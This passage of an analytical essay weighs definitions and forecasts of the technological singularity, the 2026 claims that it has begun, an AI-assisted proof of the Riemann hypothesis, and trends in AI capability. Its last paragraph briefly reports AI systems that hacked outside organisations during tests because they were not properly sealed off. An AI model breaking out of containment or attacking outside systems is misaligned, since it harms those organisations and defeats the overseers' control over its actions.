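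But these are reasons to put a date in the hypothesis, and the word "singularity" can mean the same thing without one. In 1758 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in the middle of the following April. It did so a month early, on 13 March, and people still accepted that it was Halley's comet. If an event with all three of Eden's characteristics happened in 2080, people would surely call it a singularity and say that the forecasts had been thirty years too early.

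So it seems best to leave the date out of the definition and put it in a separate hypothesis that an event with these three characteristics will happen by the end of 2050. If it doesn't, the hypothesis will have failed, as Good's forecast did, but the definition will still be usable. But the date makes the hypothesis testable only if people can agree on whether the event has happened, and the best-known forecasts are not all about the same event.

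### What Vinge and Kurzweil were dating

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023. Whether he was right depends on which version of his prediction we check. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but in the essay itself, he predicted that it would be created in that time.

The second forecast failed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, scored far below human level on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale. The first forecast is harder to judge, because we might not learn that people had the means until somebody used them. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

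In both versions, Vinge dates only the superhuman mind, and he expects the break in history a little later. He asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the new mind appears, but offers only analogies. He bases his range of years largely on computer hardware. He reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware to match the human brain was ten to forty years away. That means 2002 to 2032, very close to Vinge's range.

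Fortune (2026) summarises Kurzweil's predictions as human-level AI in about 2029 and a merger of humans and computers in about 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*.

Kurzweil has changed his dates less than his descriptions of what will happen on them. On the radio programme Science Friday, he recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test and could do basically anything a human can do. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, an unofficial summary of a podcast interview, reports that he requires expertise across thousands of fields. No human has such broad expertise, so a machine that met this standard would be well past human level as Chalmers defines it. In the same interview, Kurzweil expects that by 2029 "everyone will accept" that AGI exists, which is a forecast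 about opinion as well as machines.

At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, he said that the definition of AGI might be vague but that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*). It is hard to see how he can be certain of the date if he is unsure what would count as AGI.

The meaning of 2045 has shifted too. In the 2005 book, the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence when the book was written. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a later version, in which people multiply their own "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. When Kurzweil lectured at MIT in October 2025, the figure was "a millionfold", according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

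Kurzweil lowered the threshold from a billionfold to a millionfold increase in intelligence but kept the date at 2045. The new threshold is a thousand times lower, or about ten doublings, so if intelligence doubled every year, it would be reached ten years earlier, in 2035. Either he now expects slower growth or the date never depended much on the threshold.

### Did Turing expect human-level machines by 2050?

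Eden says that von Neumann's notion of a singularity coincides in time with Alan Turing's expectation, in 1950, that machines would be as intelligent as the average human by 2050. But Turing's forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) was for "about fifty years' time", which means about 2000.

He was also forecasting something much easier than human-level AI. In his imitation game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. If the machine were indistinguishable from a person, the chance would be 50%, so his forecast could hold even if interrogators were usually right. He thought the machine would need about 10^9 binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes.

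Turing also believed that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Eden's 2050 may come from a 1952 BBC discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and two others, which IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* describes. Newman asked about a contest in which the interrogator could ask anything, and Turing answered that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance. That means 2052 at the earliest, which doesn't support "by 2050", and Eden cites the 1950 paper, not the discussion.

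Turing's date, the end of the twentieth century, therefore matches Good's rather than Eden's. "Mid-century" more likely comes from Kurzweil's 2045 and the expert surveys of the time. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a survey by Müller and Bostrom, published in 2016, in which the median top-cited AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and 90% by 2070. If superintelligence takes some years to follow, that estimate implies a less than even chance of a singularity by mid-century.

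### Forecasts available in 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central dates for AGI in the 2030s, while expert surveys give later dates. The largest recent survey it reports, by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected responses in 2023, before most of the recent progress.

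The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel on AI. According to AIMultiple, 205 experts and 52 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) responded between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute published their dates in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. Its figures here come from its question list of 26 July 2026, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

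| Who forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
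| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The two Metaculus events differ mainly in difficulty. For the weaker one, a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old Atari game. The requirements for the stronger one include passing a two-hour Turing test with expert judges and directing a robot to assemble a model car.

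The institute's panel considered a more demanding event, in which AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast also depends on whether most panellists agree that AGI exists. A forecasting question needs some way to be decided, and a vote of experts is at least clear, although Turing thought it absurd to settle what "think" means by "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll".

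The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives a chance of only about 40% by 2050, half of 80%, so experts who seem to expect AGI by mid-century actually think it slightly less likely than not by then. They may be too cautious, since the institute says in another 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

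The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models a series of milestones. The first is AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff, and later ones include AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, a stricter definition doesn't delay the date by much. Requiring AI to handle year-long tasks instead of month-long ones adds 14 to 16 months, since a twelvefold increase takes about 3.6 doublings.

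### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

The dates in the table run from 2028 to 2116. Comparing one group's forecasts for different events gives some idea of how much of that range comes from the definitions. On Metaculus, where many people probably answered both questions, the stricter definition adds about four years. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, changing the event adds 69 years. By contrast, the experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel differ by only three years on the same event.

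The 69-year gap is strange, given how Grace and colleagues defined the two events. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be close. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work and to ignore whether employers would adopt them. This conflicts with the explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the gap exists because full automation also requires economic deployment.

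Much of the gap therefore seems to come from wording. Respondents may picture a very capable computer when they read "every task", but plumbers and nurses when they read "every occupation". The answers also shifted a lot within a year. In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. The first has since moved 13 years earlier and the second 48. When respondents give such different dates for nearly the same event, we shouldn't put much weight on whether a median falls just before or after 2050.

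Metaculus forecasters expect their stronger event about 15 years before the institute's superforecasters expect AGI. Some of that gap must come from the institute's stricter standard, but people who choose to forecast AI on a website may also expect faster progress than people whom an institute recruits. We can't separate the two effects without asking both groups the same question.

Under a loose enough definition, the date has already passed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026). AIMultiple combines AGI and the singularity, presenting eleven surveys as estimates of when "AGI/singularity" might occur, though Kurzweil puts sixteen years between the two. If human-level AI came in 2047, the singularity would come in 2063 with Kurzweil's gap, but could come as early as 2047 on Vinge's view.

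### Which of the three characteristics do the forecasts cover?

Most of these forecasts concern AI at or somewhat above human level, which in most accounts comes before superintelligence, though the strictest definitions come close to it. A system that beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation would be far more versatile than any person, but it could fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because it might not far exceed the best human in any single field. Of the forecasts described here, only the AI Futures model includes superintelligence as a separate event.

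That model also includes acceleration, since it lets AI speed up AI research. The forecasts in the table don't cover it. Someone who expects AGI in 2047 could expect progress to be speeding up, steady or slowing down when it arrives. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about acceleration in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

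None of these forecasts gives a date for a discontinuity in human history. Full automation of labour comes closest, because it could end most adults' need to work. But Grace and colleagues asked only when machines could do all the work, and people might keep their jobs for decades after that because of law, habit or preference. A forecaster could accept every date in the table and still expect most adults to have jobs in 2120.

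## Has the singularity begun, as some said in 2026?

Most forecasters in 2026 still put human-level AI some years ahead, but several technology company heads said that the singularity had started. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collects the main remarks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk then wrote on X that it had arrived, and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI said that we had reached it.

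The scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of these executives had defined the term. Reporters defined it for them, but in different ways. The Week describes roughly an intelligence explosion, a point at which people can no longer keep up with how fast AI improves itself. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes a prediction horizon, a threshold beyond which nobody can predict the technology's progress.

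Musk made a narrower claim on 22 November. According to El Cronista (2026), the commentator Liv Boeree had joked that a nineteenth-century question about where a function equals zero now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar AI company. Musk replied that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed readers to the singularity. He didn't name a model or give evidence, but the day before he had called a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis a feat of superintelligence.

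Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered within hours. In a post reproduced by NDTV (2026), he called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" that cannot yet drive a car in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot can come close to what an 8-year-old does with no prior training.

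### What happened with the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes in a complex number and returns another. The inputs at which it returns zero, called its zeros, determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from a standard estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane.

Some reports in 2026 said that AI had proved the hypothesis, and others said it had only improved a related bound. Both are right, because they describe two results about three months apart.

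The bound came first. According to an Anthropic post last updated on 13 August, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic said it didn't expect the same techniques to prove the whole hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

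On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Anthropic declined to comment. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the conjecture to a family of similar functions.

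A Lean check can mislead if the code proves a different statement from the intended one, or if the checking program accepts a bad step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes several checkers written in different programming languages, two of them formally proven not to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November.

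People have taken longer to understand the proof. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he said on 23 November that this was a joke. Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it and began a written account. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that his account explains the basic argument in 15 steps. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the central idea on 2 December. That month the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof.

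The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. That delay is no reason to doubt the proof. The formal checks are about as strong as checks of this kind can be, and Root.cz had found no documented report of a serious error by the end of November.

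### Superhuman mathematics and ordinary driving

So Musk was reacting to a genuine result, but it is less clear whether the result was Claude's. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics. If neither could have done it alone, the superhuman mathematician of November was Alpöge and Claude together.

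The August result was much smaller, but it is better evidence of what Claude can do by itself. The staff member who prompted Claude contributed little besides messages such as "keep going", and Claude chose the mathematics.

A rival proof allows a rough comparison with human work done without AI. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft on the same day as Alpöge, after working without AI for almost 12 years. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that people using AI have since found possible gaps in Masullo's argument. If he repairs them, he will have shown that one person could prove the hypothesis without AI, though far more slowly.

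The best systems seem superhuman at finding proofs, but they may not be superhuman at the rest of mathematics. Alpöge admits that his code contains many unnecessary developments, and mathematicians want to know both that a theorem is true and why. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, certifies only correctness. It cannot check whether a machine's argument resembles one a person would give.

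Proofs are also an unusually good subject for AI, because a program can check each attempt immediately and as often as needed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that a system could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research, where judging a result takes expertise, provides some evidence for this. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

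Of LeCun's two examples, driving is the better test of intelligence. A robot may fail because it has poor hands, but a car already has wheels, brakes and cameras, and a person can drive it using little more than sight and judgement. One person objected to LeCun that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. That is compatible with what LeCun wrote, because those services run in limited areas and he was asking for a car that can go anywhere.

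He used the figure of 20 hours to make a separate point about how much practice a learner needs. Another reply noted that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. But those years taught the teenager about roads, pedestrians and weather in general, and LeCun finds that AI lacks the ability to reuse such knowledge in a new task. Bostrom made a similar complaint to Business Insider, saying that today's AI is like a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it doesn't keep learning from experience.

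Superintelligence had not arrived by December 2026 under Bostrom's standard of superiority in practically every field. A shortfall in driving alone might be a minor exception, but a shortfall in learning on the job is too broad to be one, because nearly every profession depends on such learning.

### Is progress still speeding up?

The proof shows how capable AI was in November, but it is little evidence of whether progress was accelerating. Understanding AI calls the period before it the craziest six months in the history of mathematics. That period began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. A result on the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September, and 706 results were released together in October. But a list of milestones is weak evidence of acceleration in AI, just as it is in cosmic history.

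The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more systematic measure. Its top score was 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the top score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. So the rate of improvement increased once, in 2024, and has been nearly constant since.

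The research group METR measures AI models by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that it had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and from Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

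The index grows in a straight line and METR's task length grows exponentially, but they may well be tracking the same progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the index rose by 24 points while METR's figure doubled almost six times, which is about four points per doubling. If that relation still holds, a steady 14 or 15 points a year means that task length doubles every three to four months. In that case, sceptics who cite the index to show that progress is steady and enthusiasts who cite METR to show that it is accelerating are relying on equivalent evidence.

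The stricter kind of acceleration, in which doubling times keep shrinking, would show up on both scales. Both show the doubling time shortening once, around 2024. METR can't tell whether it has started to shorten again, because its tasks are too short. In May 2026 it estimated a task length of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If task length starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches 128 hours after a year. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, it reaches about 170 hours. Both values are far above what METR can measure, and the second path would lead to a finite-time singularity if it continued.

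Anthropic, which publishes figures on the feedback itself, says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude models made the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. It also measures the share of work Claude leads, which can rise without a similar rise in the speed of research. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be larger if the people Claude freed sped up the remaining work. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace so far, as one would expect at this level.

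This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is about three-fifths as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. It is also compatible with Bostrom's remark that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and with technology executive Robert Szczerba's view, quoted in The Week, that there is no evidence of a runaway cycle.

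More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper in September 2026 about the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to Exame's report on it, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. The paper is a serious warning about something that had not happened when they wrote it.

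The Riemann proof could matter here if the same skill also helps with designing AI. Understanding AI says this is possible, since improving a model also involves a lot of mathematical optimisation, but adds that nobody knows.

### Jobs, output and surprised forecasters

At least one trend in mathematics has jumped. Norman Levinson showed in 1974 that more than a third of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, and by 2020 mathematicians had raised the proven proportion to 41.6%, a gain of about 0.18 percentage points a year. Claude's August result added 25.6 points, six years after the previous record, and in November the proportion reached 100%. The August gain would have taken about 140 years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' formula it was a jump of about 135 years, well over the threshold for a large one.

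Few people outside mathematics will have noticed any difference in their lives. The economic figures show change, but far less than a break in history would require. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August) finds that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which programmers' coding activity rose by up to 180% when they used AI, but software releases rose by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

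Employment has shifted for one group. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. This matters greatly to those workers and may be the beginning of something much larger. But most adults still have to work for a living, and people still make the most important decisions.

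The best case for a discontinuity comes from forecasting. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Even Anthropic, which had access to the model, gave little sign in August that it expected a proof that year.

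It isn't remarkable for one event to happen after forecasters gave it a 10% chance, because about one in ten such events should happen if the forecasts are good. A run of errors in the same direction is more serious, and the institute suspects that its experts underestimate AI progress. But forecasts with a consistent bias are still useful once people know how large the bias is, because they can correct for it. A prediction horizon would require forecasts to become erratic, with some events coming far earlier than predicted and others far later, so that no correction helped. Nobody has yet shown that this has happened. Mathematicians also foresaw the content of the result, since nearly all of them already believed the hypothesis.

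Bostrom compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, arguing that people might cross into it without noticing. If so, ordinary life in December 2026 isn't evidence either way, and the case that the singularity has begun has to rest on a forecast of what AI will do next.

### Verdicts under three definitions

Whether the claims of 2026 are right depends on how the singularity is defined. Two alternatives to Eden's definition are accelerating change, in the sense Sandberg attributes to Kurzweil and Smart, and Nordhaus's threshold of 20% economic growth a year.

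| Definition | Verdict in December 2026 | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eden's three characteristics | No. Growth is accelerating in the weak sense, but AI lacks breadth and human life has not broken with its past | AI that surpasses the best experts in nearly every field and learns new work as it goes, together with the end of some basic feature of human life, such as the need to work, within a few decades |
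| Accelerating change | Yes, but since long before 2026 | Several years in which AI and computing improved by ever smaller amounts |
| Growth above 20% a year | No. No large economy is close | Several years of such growth in a large economy, without a recovery from war or a new oilfield to explain it |

The definition in the second row supports Musk and Altman less than it seems to, because it gives no reason to pick 2026. Computing has become cheaper at an exponential rate since the 1940s, so by that definition the singularity was well under way decades earlier.

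If every term in Eden's formula is read loosely enough to make Musk right, the singularity might already have begun in 2016. To defend Musk, someone could count superhuman mathematics as superintelligence, rising absolute growth as acceleration, and the jump in the proportion of zeros as a discontinuity. In 2016, computing was also getting cheaper, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go about ten years earlier than many experts had expected.

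The claim that the singularity has begun is harder to test than the claim that it has arrived. If superintelligence transforms the world in the 2030s, historians may well date the start to 2026, much as they date the start of the Industrial Revolution to years when most people were still farming. They won't if progress stalls. Hassabis's "foothills" metaphor also depends on what comes later, since a slope is a foothill only if there is a mountain behind it. Both claims are forecasts, though phrased in the present tense, so no measurement made in 2026 could settle them.

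Musk and LeCun, by contrast, hardly disagree about what AI can do now. LeCun didn't dispute the proof, and Musk didn't claim that any car can drive everywhere. They disagree about whether "superintelligence" can describe a system with such uneven abilities, which is a conceptual question that proving more theorems won't resolve. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week also quotes, would reject the question because they think there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing.

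Other disputes are about facts. In the summer Musk had also pointed to AI systems that hacked outside organisations during tests. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetence, telling Live Science that the systems had not been properly sealed off. Testers could find out who is closer to the truth by running the same models in a well-built enclosure. Researchers can also test Szczerba's disagreement with anyone who believes that runaway self-improvement has begun, by checking whether the feedback has passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold.
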